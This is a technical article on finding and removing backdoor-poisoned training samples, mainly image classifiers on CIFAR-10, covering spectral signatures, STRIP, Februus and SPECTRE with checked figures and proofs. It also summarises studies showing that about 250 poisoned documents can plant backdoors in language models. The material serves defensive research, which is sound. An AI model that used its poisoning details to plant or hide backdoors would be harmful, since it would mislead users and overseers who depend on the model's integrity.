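# Finding and Removing Backdoor Samples: Spectral Signatures, STRIP and Trigger Restoration

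## Backdoors planted through training data and what the defender has

A backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, it gives an answer that an attacker chose beforehand. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training examples, because large networks need more of them than anyone can check by hand. In an early demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a network could match the state of the art on its user's own validation samples and still misbehave on inputs the attacker chose.

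Three kinds of defence are used to look for the trigger in data rather than in the model's weights. Spectral signatures scores training samples by the activations they produce in the network. STRIP blends an input with other images and measures how much the prediction varies, while Februus cuts out the suspected trigger and fills in the gap. Their effectiveness depends heavily on the kind of trigger and on what the defender has access to.

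### Cars under the label "cat"

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned it in many different ways in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, and one of their cases is the example used throughout. The attacker adds 500 pictures of cars, each with a single brown pixel in the middle, to the training set and labels them "cat". Anyone who noticed the pixel would probably take it for dirt on the car. These 500 pictures are the poisoned samples, and "cat" is the target class.

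Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors on the training set, which now holds 5,000 plain cars labelled as cars and 500 cars with a brown pixel labelled as cats. Only the pixel distinguishes the two groups. A network can fit both by giving the pixel enough weight to override the wheels, the windscreen and all other features of a car. A large network could in principle memorise the 500 pictures instead, but then the pixel would have no effect on cars it had never seen. The attack requires no change to the training code.

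Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The poisoned network reached 92.39%, compared with 92.67% for a network that Tran and colleagues trained on clean data. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. When the brown pixel was added to 1,000 test images of cars, the poisoned network classified 92.00% of them as cats, compared with 0.10% (one image) for the clean network.

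Ordinary testing shows the user only the clean accuracy. The gap between the two networks is 28 test images out of 10,000, which is well within the noise, since the poisoned networks in the same series of experiments scored from 92.17% to 93.25%, some of them above the clean one. To see the backdoor, the user would have to test with the trigger, which only the attacker knows and which could have any shape, size or position. Splitting a test set off from the suspect data does not help either, because if a marked car labeled "cat" ends up in that test set, the network's answer of "cat" counts as correct.

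### What triggers look like and where they work

The brown pixel is a very small patch trigger, a type that replaces one spot in the image and leaves the rest unchanged. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used, among others, a square of nine pixels in the corner of a handwritten digit image. A blended trigger is a faint overlay on the picture. In one of *STRIP*'s tests, a Hello Kitty cartoon at 70% transparency covered the whole of every triggered CIFAR-10 image, and the attack success rate was 99.98%.

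A warped trigger adds no content to an image but bends it slightly, always in the same way. Nguyen and Tran (2021) proposed this type in *WaNet* and argued that it undermines defences that assume a trigger is a patch. This matters most for a method like Februus, which has to find a region to cut out.

Triggers also differ in how widely they work. An input-agnostic trigger is a fixed mark that works on any input, such as black-rimmed glasses that make a face-recognition system identify every wearer as the same privileged person. A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. Gao and colleagues built one for CIFAR-10 with seven source classes and "horse" as the target. It succeeded on 98.20% of images from the source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. A sample-specific trigger changes from one input to the next, so a pattern copied from one image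 may not work on another. STRIP relies on the trigger being input-agnostic, since it looks for a prediction that stays the same however much the rest of the image changes. Tran and colleagues measured the brown pixel's effect on cars only, so their figures do not show whether it would also make the model classify a ship as a cat.

In the running example, the poisoned samples have false labels, so a person checking the pictures labelled "cat" would find that about one in eleven shows a car. In a clean-label attack, the altered samples keep labels that look correct, such as altered pictures of cats still labelled "cat", so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

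### Features

Spectral signatures works on an image's features rather than its pixels. A CIFAR-10 image enters the network as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the final layer produces ten scores, one per class. The first layers mostly respond to edges, while later layers respond to more abstract properties that help to tell the classes apart. The list of numbers at a late layer is the image's features, or latent representation. This list describes a point in a space with many dimensions, where images that the network treats alike lie close together even if their pixels have little in common.

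A marked car has an unusual representation in that space, because its features must lead the final layer to "cat" on the basis of a pixel rather than anything catlike in the image. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies any signal that helps with classification, and that the trigger is a very strong one because it determines the label by itself. The late layers should therefore contain a clear trace of it. When the researchers ran their detection method directly on the pixels, the trace was too weak to find.

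In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) plotted the outputs of the last fully connected layer for a clean CIFAR-10 model and a backdoored one. On clean images the two models had learned similar features, which fits their near-identical accuracy. Adding the trigger pushed the features towards the target class.

The underlying assumption, called latent separability, is that poisoned and clean samples within one class lie apart in feature space. Training does not guarantee this. It penalises wrong labels, but once the model labels a car image containing the trigger as a cat, as the attacker wanted, nothing in training requires that image's features to differ from those of real cats. Tran and colleagues also require the gap between poisoned and clean samples to be much larger than the differences among the clean samples.

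### Counting the poison and the mistakes

Papers report the amount of poison in ways that are easy to misread. Below, "poisoning rate" always means poisoned samples as a share of the whole training set. The "5%" in Tran and colleagues' tables instead means 250 poisoned images relative to the 5,000 clean images of a single class. The table below compares the figures for the two amounts they used, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

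| Images added under "cat" | Percentage as reported | Share of the "cat" class after the addition | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 10% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Reducing the number of poisoned car images from 500 to 250 lowered the attack success rate to 83.30%, below the roughly 90% that Tran and colleagues required to count a backdoor as planted.

Nguyen and Tran calculate the percentage over the whole training set, so their 10% on CIFAR-10 is about 5,000 images, ten times as many as the "10%" in the table. All of these images are given the same label, so more than half of the images with that label are poisoned, and a method that searches each class for a small, unusual minority won't find one. Gao and colleagues' example with handwritten digits is much closer to the car example, with 600 poisoned samples out of 50,000, or 1.2%.

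A detector's false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs it flags as poisoned, and its false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs it passes as clean. Lowering one usually raises the other. A defender with some trusted clean images can estimate the false rejection rate directly. Gao and colleagues have the user set this rate in advance, for instance at 1%, and accept the resulting false acceptance rate. Estimating the false acceptance rate requires triggered inputs, which a real defender normally cannot identify, so published figures come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

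Poisoned images are rare, so even a 1% false rejection rate matters. Applied to the 50,000 clean images of CIFAR-10, it discards 500 of them, as many as there are car images marked with the trigger.

Poisoned samples can be far rarer still in the training data of language models. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would be an implausible amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned documents averaged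 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents were about as long, the largest model's corpus would hold about 155 million of them, and a filter with a false rejection rate of 1% would discard about 1.5 million clean documents while looking for the 250 poisoned ones.

Souly and colleagues tested only a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish, and did not test whether it would persist through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic wrote in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors from pretraining can survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, without showing up in ordinary capability tests. In 161 fine-tuning runs on another 4-billion-parameter model,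 *SilentCall* (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, decided whether the backdoor took hold.

### Two defenders

In Tran and colleagues' paper, the defender trains the model on outside data that may contain poisoned samples. The attacker may know the network's architecture and the training algorithm but does not run the training. The defender has every poisoned sample, mixed in with the clean ones, and can inspect the features of a network trained on all of them. The method does not require any samples known to be clean, but it does require an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, which in practice the defender has to guess.

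Gao and colleagues assume the opposite situation, in which a company has outsourced its training or downloaded a finished model, and the attacker had full access to the training data and the network. The defender has the model, a small held-out clean set and a stream of inputs to classify. The attacker keeps the poisoned samples, so Gao and colleagues count spectral signatures among the defences that cannot work in their setting. STRIP needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can run without access to the model's inner layers.

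Doan and colleagues make similar assumptions, with two differences. Their defender can easily collect many clean, unlabeled images and uses them to train the part of Februus that does the repainting. Their defender also often cannot refuse an input. A self-driving car that meets a stop sign with a suspicious sticker still has to decide whether to brake, so an alarm alone is of little use, and Februus tries to repair the image and classify it anyway. Unlike STRIP, Februus needs access to the network's internals, because Grad-CAM, which it uses to map the regions of an image that drove a prediction, works from the network's gradients.

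Nguyen and Tran classify defences in the same way. They list spectral signatures as a training defence and STRIP and Februus as testing-time defences. A third group checks or repairs a trained model before deployment.

The owner of a suspect training set can still use the run-time tests by training a model on the set and then passing the training images through it as if they were new inputs. This adapts the tests to a different use, so error rates measured on a stream of inputs may not apply. STRIP and Februus also use clean images that the defender trusts, and someone whose whole data set came from the web may not have any.

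## Spectral signatures: scoring training samples by their features

Tran and colleagues try to detect poisoned samples as outliers within each class. They find the direction in feature space along which the class's samples vary most, because they expect a group of poisoned samples to add variation in that direction. They then delete the samples that lie furthest from the class mean along it.

The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate quantities such as averages when an adversary has corrupted part of the data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter that finds a direction in which the corrupted points stand out. The filter calculates how far uncorrupted data should extend in that direction, discards the points beyond that distance, and repeats. Tran and colleagues instead make a single pass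 and delete a fixed number of samples.

### The algorithm

The defender supplies the training set, an untrained network, the layer to read features from, and an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned samples.

1. Train the network on the whole suspect set, poison included.
2. Take one class, say the 5,500 images labelled "cat", and record the features of each image, a list of d numbers.
3. Average the lists and subtract the average from each. The results form a matrix M with one row per image and d columns.
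4. Compute v, the top right singular vector of M, which is the direction of length one along which the rows spread the most.
5. Score each image by ((features − average) · v)², its squared distance from the average, measured along v only.
6. Delete the 1.5ε images with the highest scores.
7. Do the same for every other class, then retrain the network from random weights on what is left.

The first step deliberately produces a backdoored network, because only a network that has learned the trigger gives marked cars unusual features. The defender throws that network away at the end, since its weights contain the backdoor.

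With ε set to 500, step 6 deletes 750 of the 5,500 "cat" images. If these include all 500 marked cars, the other 250 are real cats. The factor of 1.5 allows for some unusual cat images scoring higher than the cars, but deleting the extra images removes clean data from every class, including the nine that contain no poison.

Step 5 squares the projection so that the sign of v doesn't matter. If v is a top singular vector then so is −v, and software may return either, so the poisoned samples can end up on the positive or the negative side. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which uses the method in federated learning (where many parties train a shared model), leaves the projection unsquared and flags samples far above the mean, which works only if an earlier step fixes the sign.

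The method takes modest computation because it needs only one singular vector per class, which standard iterative methods can find without computing the rest. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) computed the full decomposition instead, and the default routine ran out of memory on matrices of about 5,000 by 8,192.

Tran and colleagues used a ResNet, a common type of image network, with three groups of five residual units (small stacks of layers whose input is added back to their output). They took features from the second-to-last unit because the method removed more poisoned images there, on average, than at any other unit. A real defender could not choose a layer this way because they would not know which images were poisoned. However, Tran and colleagues report that the method also removed the backdoor when it used features from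 many of the later layers, so the choice probably matters little for these attacks.

The paper uses ε in three ways. In the algorithm it is a number of images, in the results tables it is a percentage of the clean class (500 images added to 5,000 are "10%"), and in the theory it is the poisoned fraction of the class after the images are added (500 of 5,500, or one eleventh). From here on, ε means this fraction. Since the paper uses the same symbol for the number of images the attacker poisons and the defender's upper bound on that number, the defender in its experiments appears to have known exactly how many poisoned images to look for.

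### Variance along a direction

The features of the "cat" images form a cloud of points centred on their average. A vector u of length one represents a direction through this centre. Subtracting the average from an image's features and taking the dot product with u gives the image's position along that direction. The variance along u is the average of the squares of these dot products.

The covariance matrix C is a d by d table showing how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The variance along any direction u is uᵀCu. The direction with the largest variance is the top eigenvector of C, which is also v, the top right singular vector of M. The square of M's top singular value is the sum of all the scores in step 5, and dividing it by the number of images gives the variance along v.

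A small group of outliers can dominate this calculation because of the squares. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that if a small share of the points causes a large rise in the variance along some direction, many of those points must lie at its extremes. So the direction in which outliers inflate the variance is also the direction in which to look for them. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an example with genetic data from Europeans. The top two singular vectors of the clean data reproduce a rough map of Europe, and a small number of corrupted samples distorts it completely.

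### Why pixels, lengths and random directions do worse

Tran and colleagues took 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones and plotted three statistics for both the raw pixels and the features: the length of the vector (its norm), its projection on a random direction, and its projection on the top singular vector. Only the projection of the features on their top singular vector separated the two groups clearly.

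Scoring samples by their raw pixels fails because photographs of the same class vary so much. One may show a black cat on a white sofa and another a white cat on dark grass, while the trigger changes only 3 of the 3,072 numbers in an image. Training normally also uses flipped and shifted copies of the pictures, which moves the trigger pixel. The signal was still too weak when Tran and colleagues trained without these copies.

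The norms (lengths) of the feature vectors separate the groups somewhat, but with a large overlap. We can see why from the paper's statistics, though the following calculation is not in the paper. Adding the marked cars moved the average of the "cat" features by 7.343. If the cars make up one eleventh of the class, their own average must be eleven times that distance from the real cats' average, or about 81. The average vector has a length of 89.409 for the clean cats and 89.690 for the mixed class, so the shift must be almost exactly at right angles to the clean cats' average. Moving 81 units at right angles from the tip of a vector of length 89 gives a vector of length about 120. Comparing only lengths therefore reduces the gap from 81 to about 31, and the ordinary differences between cats blur it further.

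A random direction does badly for another reason. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is close to perpendicular to any given line. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) retested the method on CIFAR-10 with 4,096-dimensional features. With that many dimensions, projecting a displacement onto a random direction typically leaves 1/64 of its length, so the 81 units become about 1.3. The cats' spread shrinks too, but it includes variation from every direction in which cats differ, while the cars' displacement lies in only one.

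Tran and colleagues also tried some existing techniques that use robust statistics to protect the training process, but these could not reliably detect the poisoned samples.

### The lemma and its proof

When is the top direction certain to work? Let Δ be the vector between the average features of the clean samples and those of the poisoned ones, and ‖Δ‖ its length. Let σ² be a ceiling on the variance in every direction, within the clean group and within the poisoned group. Tran and colleagues' lemma states that the two groups are separable if ε is below one half and

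‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Clean and poisoned samples are "separable" if there is a threshold distance from the class average along v such that less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie within it. The averages of the two groups must therefore be far apart compared with the spread inside each group, and the rarer the poisoned samples are, the further apart the averages must be.

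With 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, this definition allows up to 454 clean images above the threshold and up to 45 poisoned ones below it. In the worst case, the 454 clean images have the highest scores of all, so deleting the top 750 images removes only 296 of the poisoned ones. The paper's comment that deleting the top share ε essentially guarantees the removal of all the poison is true only in more favorable cases.

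The proof has two steps. The first shows that v has to lean towards Δ. Let C be the covariance matrix of the clean samples, P that of the poisoned samples and F that of the whole class. Then

F = (1 − ε)C + εP + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term comes from the gap between the two averages. Along a direction u it adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)(Δ · u)², which is largest when u points along Δ and zero when u is at right angles to it. Along Δ the added variance is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Since v is the direction of largest variance, the variance along v must be at least this much. The first two terms can supply at most σ² of it, so the gap between the averages has to supply the rest:

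ε(1 − ε)(Δ · v)² ≥ ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² − σ².

If the lemma's condition holds, σ² is small enough that this gives (Δ · v)² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖². Projecting onto v preserves at least two thirds of the squared distance between the averages, and the gap |Δ · v| between the projected averages is at least 2σ/√ε.

The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/k² of the samples from any distribution with finite variance lie more than k standard deviations from their average. With k = 1/√ε, at most a share ε of the clean samples lie more than σ/√ε from the clean average along v. Because clean samples are the majority, the class average is only ε|Δ · v| from the clean average. A threshold of ε|Δ · v| + σ/√ε around the class average therefore includes almost all clean samples. A poisoned sample falls inside it only if it lies at least (1 − 2ε)|Δ · v| − σ/√ε from the poisoned average, and Chebyshev's inequality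 limits how many do. The published proof leaves out the factor 1 − 2ε, which makes a large difference unless poison is rare. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary.

These results concern idealised distributions. The paper also gives a version for finite samples, which requires ε below one quarter, ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε and a sample size proportional to d/ε times a logarithm. With 4,096 features and ε at one eleventh, d/ε is about 45,000 even before the logarithm, but the class has only 5,500 images. The proof does not specify the constant of proportionality, so this comparison is rough, but the theorem probably does not cover the experiments.

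### The lemma against the measured features

Tran and colleagues published feature statistics for two of their attacks, one using the marked cars labelled "cat" and the other using airplanes marked with a grey pixel and labelled "bird". These statistics are enough to check the lemma, though the paper does not do so. The first three rows of the table below are the published measurements. The other rows are calculated from them, assuming 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,500, as in the paper's plots.

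| | Planes labelled "bird" | Cars labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the class average | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Top singular value, clean class | 1,194 | 1,017 |
| Top singular value, with poison | 1,613 | 1,884 |
| Distance between the averages, ‖Δ‖ | 68 | 81 |
| ‖Δ‖² | 4,600 | 6,500 |
| Largest variance in the clean class | 285 | 207 |
| ‖Δ‖² required by the lemma | 18,800 | 13,700 |
| Variance the poison adds along Δ | 384 | 539 |

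For the birds, the distance between the averages is the shift of 6.194 times eleven, or about 68. The largest clean variance is 1,194 squared divided by 5,000 images, or about 285. The lemma requires the squared distance to be at least six times that variance divided by one eleventh, which is about 18,800. The actual squared distance is about 4,600, or about a quarter of the requirement. For the cats, the squared distance is about half of what the lemma requires. Yet the method deleted all but 7 of the 500 planes and all 500 cars. The lemma's condition is sufficient for separation, but these two cases show that it isn't necessary.

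It is unclear which matrix the singular values come from. The paper's text says the centred feature matrix, which is the reading used in the table, but the caption says the covariance matrix. Under the caption's reading, 1,194 would itself be the largest variance and the lemma would require about 79,000, so the condition fails under both readings. The text's description fits the numbers better. If 1,884 were a variance, the 500 marked cars would need a variance of at least 4,600 in some direction, more than four times that of the clean cats in any direction.

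The top direction depends on how the last row of the table compares with the largest clean variance. If the poisoned images vary no more among themselves than the clean ones do, any direction at right angles to Δ has a variance of at most 285 for the birds, while the direction of Δ has a variance of at least 384. The top direction must therefore lie partly along Δ.

Under the same assumption, the rise in the top singular value gives a lower bound on how much of the distance between the averages remains after projection on v. At least 48 of the 68 units remain for the birds, and at least 73 of the 81 for the cats. The two groups are therefore at least 2.8 clean standard deviations apart for the birds and at least 5.1 for the cats. This agrees with the detection results, in which the method missed 7 planes among the birds and no cars among the cats.

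Chebyshev's inequality accounts for much of the remaining slack. It holds for any distribution with finite variance, so it allows up to 9% of the clean images to lie more than 3.3 standard deviations from the mean. For a normal distribution, the figure is about 0.09%. Diakonikolas and colleagues found a similar gap between proof and practice. A direct implementation of the filter from *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) removed no outliers in many realistic cases, and they had to tune its cut-off on data.

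The method should likely start to get less reliable when the variance added by the poison drops below the largest clean variance. By the same arithmetic, this would happen at about 350 planes or 170 cars if the attacker used fewer images and the distances in the table stayed the same. These estimates are rough because the distances probably change with the amount of poison.

### Results on CIFAR-10

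Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four by hand and four at random, and gave each pair two or three triggers that varied in shape (a pixel, an X or an L), position and colour. They tested each of the 18 resulting backdoors with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of triggered images that a network trained on clean data assigns to the target class. A complete repair should reach this level.

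| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success rate before | Poisoned images left | Attack success rate after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (marked planes) | 250 | 74.20% | 57 | 2.00% | 1.20% |
| | 500 | 89.80% | 7 | 1.50% | 1.20% |
| Cat (marked cars) | 250 | 83.30% | 24 | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| | 500 | 92.00% | 0 | 0.00% | 0.10% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.80% | 10 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| | 500 | 93.70% | 3 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
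| Deer | 250 | 97.00% | 1 | 2.60% | 1.10% |
| | 500 | 97.60% | 1 | 1.60% | 1.10% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.80% | 0 | 1.00% | 0.80% |
| | 500 | 99.80% | 0 | 1.20% | 0.80% |

One pass missed 116 of the 4,500 poisoned images in the 18 runs with 250 each, and 19 of the 9,000 in the 18 runs with 500 each. It missed none in 20 of the 36 runs. The paper's introduction claims that retraining brings the attack success rate to within 1% of a clean network's. Only one run, the deer attack with 250 images, ended more than a percentage point above that level. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and was between 92.24% and 93.03% after retraining.

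The method missed the most poisoned images where the backdoor was weakest. Among these 36 runs, every run that left more than four poisoned images had started with an attack success rate below 90%. This fits the argument that training amplifies the trigger's signal, since a network that has only partly learned the trigger should represent it more faintly in its features. The missed images are also less dangerous because too few remain to plant the backdoor again. In one run, 57 poisoned plane images were still in the training set, yet the attack success rate after retraining was 2.00%. Hayase and colleagues found that an attack with a single-pixel trigger stops working at around 64 images.

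A referee noticed that Tran and colleagues state in one place that 250 images are enough to plant a backdoor and in another that they are not. With 250 images, 12 of the 18 backdoors passed 90% and the other six did not, so whether that number is enough depends on the trigger and the pair of classes.

On VGG, an older image network, Tran and colleagues tested the 18 backdoors only with 500 poisoned images each, because 250 often failed to plant the backdoor. The method removed every poisoned image in 13 runs and left between 1 and 23 in the others. For the two runs with the most poisoned images left (23 and 12), the reported accuracies after retraining match those of two ResNet runs on the same pairs of classes to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. If so, the paper has no valid retraining result for the method's two worst VGG runs.

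Hayase and colleagues retested the method and got worse results. With 500 poisoned images, it removed 94% of them, which would leave about 30, whereas Tran and colleagues had at most 7 left with the ResNet and 23 with VGG. With 64 to 256 poisoned images, the method failed to produce a clean network, and it made the attack more successful because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in. In Tran and colleagues' runs with 250 poisoned images, retraining always brought the attack success rate below 9%, close to the clean network's level.

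Neither paper explains the difference, but 250 images is close to the limit suggested by the rough markers above, so small changes in the trigger or the network could determine the outcome. Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to clean data that vary much more in other directions than in the one that separates the poison. Their remedy, whitening, first rescales the features to even out this variation.

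All of Tran and colleagues' attacks put a visible mark on images from one class and labeled them as another. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that, in most cases, the method found few or none of the poisoned samples from an attack that places them close to the target class in feature space.

### Classes that contain several kinds of image

An unpoisoned class can also have a direction of large variance. The referees of Tran and colleagues' paper gave the example of a class "mammals" that contains bears, dogs and cats. The direction of largest variance might then separate the bears from the other animals, and the method would delete bear samples.

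Tran and colleagues tested a version of this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". They labelled marked cars as pets in one set of runs and marked pets as cars in another. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs with pets as the target class, and left between 0 and 6 per run with cars as the target. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from between 89.8% and 99.7% to at most 0.30% in all 16 runs.

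This is a fairly mild test, because cats and dogs are among the most similar classes in CIFAR-10. Training a network to give both the same label also doesn't reward keeping their features apart, so the merged class may be less divided in feature space than it is to a person. After the authors' reply, one referee still objected that the paper had not tested harmless outliers or classes made of clearly separate groups. The referee also pointed out that dog breeds range continuously from chihuahuas to Great Danes, so even very varied dogs need not form separate groups.

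*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) takes the objection further, arguing that a trigger is indistinguishable from a rare natural feature without strong assumptions about the data. Its example is the tennis ball, which works as a trigger on networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection even though no attacker planted it. A rare feature that strongly predicts one label could spread out a class's feature vectors along one direction, just as a brown pixel does. Spectral signatures finds whichever group causes the most spread, and a defender who calls that group poisoned is assuming that natural groups of this kind are smaller or less extreme.

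### When poison makes up half of the class

The lemma requires ε to be below one half, and an experiment by Tamang shows what happens when ε reaches that limit. Tamang planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 and in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, with five training runs for each. Tamang evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for a useless score.

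On CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545, although the attack success rate at the highest poisoning rate was 97.2%. Tamang calls the last drop unexplained.

There seem to be two causes. Tamang replaces each score with its rank within its class, so that samples from different classes can be compared. Classes without poison then also have top-ranked samples, so even a perfect score can't reach an AUROC of 1. The last column of this table gives the highest AUROC possible under this ranking, calculated from the class sizes on the assumption that Tamang pools the samples of all classes.

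| Data set | Poisoned share of the target class | AUROC measured | Highest AUROC possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 16.2% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 28.0% | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.778 |

On the X-rays the score separated the poison almost perfectly at every rate, and the apparent decline comes from the ranking. On CIFAR-10 separation stayed nearly perfect until a third of the class was poisoned. Only the last row shows a real breakdown, which has a simple geometric explanation. When half of a class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the averages of the clean and poisoned samples. The two groups are then equally far from it on opposite sides, and squaring the distance removes the difference in sign. The factor 1 −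 2ε in the proof reaches zero at this point, and moving the groups further apart doesn't help. The direction v may still separate them well, but a defender would have to look at the unsquared projections to see this, and still couldn't tell from them which of the two equal-sized groups was the poison.

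## Whitening, clustering and mixture tests on the same features

Spectral signatures can miss the poison when the clean images of a class vary more along another direction. Hayase and colleagues explained the failures in their retest this way. SPECTRE, activation clustering, SCAn and Beatrix also use a network's features, but each tests for something other than the direction of largest variance.

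### An example with two features

Suppose a class has 1,000 images and the network computes only two features. Among the clean images, the first feature has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Fifty images, or 5%, are poisoned. They have the same variances as the clean images, but their mean is 6 units away along the second feature. That is six standard deviations, so a plot of the second feature alone would show two separate groups.

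The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 1.71 to the variance of the second feature, by the formula from the lemma's proof, and raises it to about 2.7. The first feature's variance is still 100, so the top direction is the first axis, where clean and poisoned images look the same. Spectral signatures would delete 75 images, about 4 of them poisoned on average, the same as in a random draw of 75.

Whitening rescales the features so that the clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. Here, it divides the first feature by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances of the whole class are now 1 and 2.7, so the direction that separates the poisoned images has the larger variance. If both groups are normally distributed, deleting 75 images now removes practically all 50 poisoned ones and about 25 clean ones.

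In a real network, the directions of large variance rarely line up with individual features. Whitening therefore multiplies the features by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the clean covariance matrix Σ, which rescales the clean data to unit variance along each eigenvector of Σ.

But the defender doesn't know which images are clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would divide the second feature by the square root of 2.7, giving every direction a variance of 1, so none would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves for an idealised case that the top direction is then effectively random, so deleting the images furthest out along it does not lower the share of poison.

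### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, a method by Hayase and colleagues, trains and retrains the network as Tran and colleagues do with spectral signatures, but scores the images of a class differently. It uses robust statistics to estimate the clean covariance from the contaminated class. Like spectral signatures, it needs a bound on the number of poisoned images but no trusted images.

1. Subtract the average from the features and keep only the k directions along which they vary most.
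2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with a robust estimator.
3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
4. Give each image a quantum entropy (QUE) score and delete the highest-scoring ones, again 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned images.

The robust estimator comes from Diakonikolas and colleagues and assumes that the clean features follow a normal distribution. Like their filter for outliers along a direction, it discards samples in repeated passes, but it identifies them using a quadratic function of the features that varies more than it would under a normal distribution. Its guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with the square of the dimension. For 4,096 dimensions, that square is almost 17 million, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images, so the method first reduces the features to k directions.

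The results depend heavily on k. Too small a k may leave out the poison's direction, while too large a k includes directions in which even clean features are far from normally distributed, which makes the estimator inaccurate. Hayase and colleagues run the method for each k, recompute the covariance from the remaining images, whiten the whole class again and choose the k with the highest average score. This rule removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. With k fixed at 20, the method removed 76.5% on average, and it removed none of the poison in at least one attack. Comparing the same average score between classes also identified the target class in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

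The score itself is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here h̃ is the whitened feature vector of an image, Σ̃ is the covariance matrix of these vectors over all images, including the poisoned ones, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and I is the identity matrix. Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The exponential of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with its exponential. A direction in which the variance is still 1 after whitening gets a weight of 1, and the direction of largest variance gets a weight of e^α. In the two-feature example with α = 4, a unit of squared distance along the poison's axis counts about 55 times as much as one along the other axis.

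Setting α to 0 makes all the weights equal, so the score is the squared length of the whitened vector divided by k. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction, which is the spectral signatures score applied to whitened features. Both extremes fail in some cases. With 62 poisoned images and a trigger that varied between them, the poison stood out in only one direction, and ordinary variation in the other directions obscured it in the squared length. With 500 poisoned images and a single fixed pixel as the trigger, the poison varied widely in many directions. The squared length separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, but the projection did not, because the top direction was 35.7 degrees away from the line between the two groups' averages. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout.

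Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the source class and "deer" as the target class. The table gives results for three triggers: a single pixel, a faint pattern of stripes, and, in a clean-label attack, a small patch in each corner of slightly altered deer pictures.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE |
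|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 500 |
| | 250 | 89.4% | 103 | 249 |
| | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 122 |
| | 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 59 |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 493 |
| | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 123 |
| | 62 | 74.4% | 0 | 62 |
| Clean-label | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 250 |
| | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 125 |
| | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 62 |

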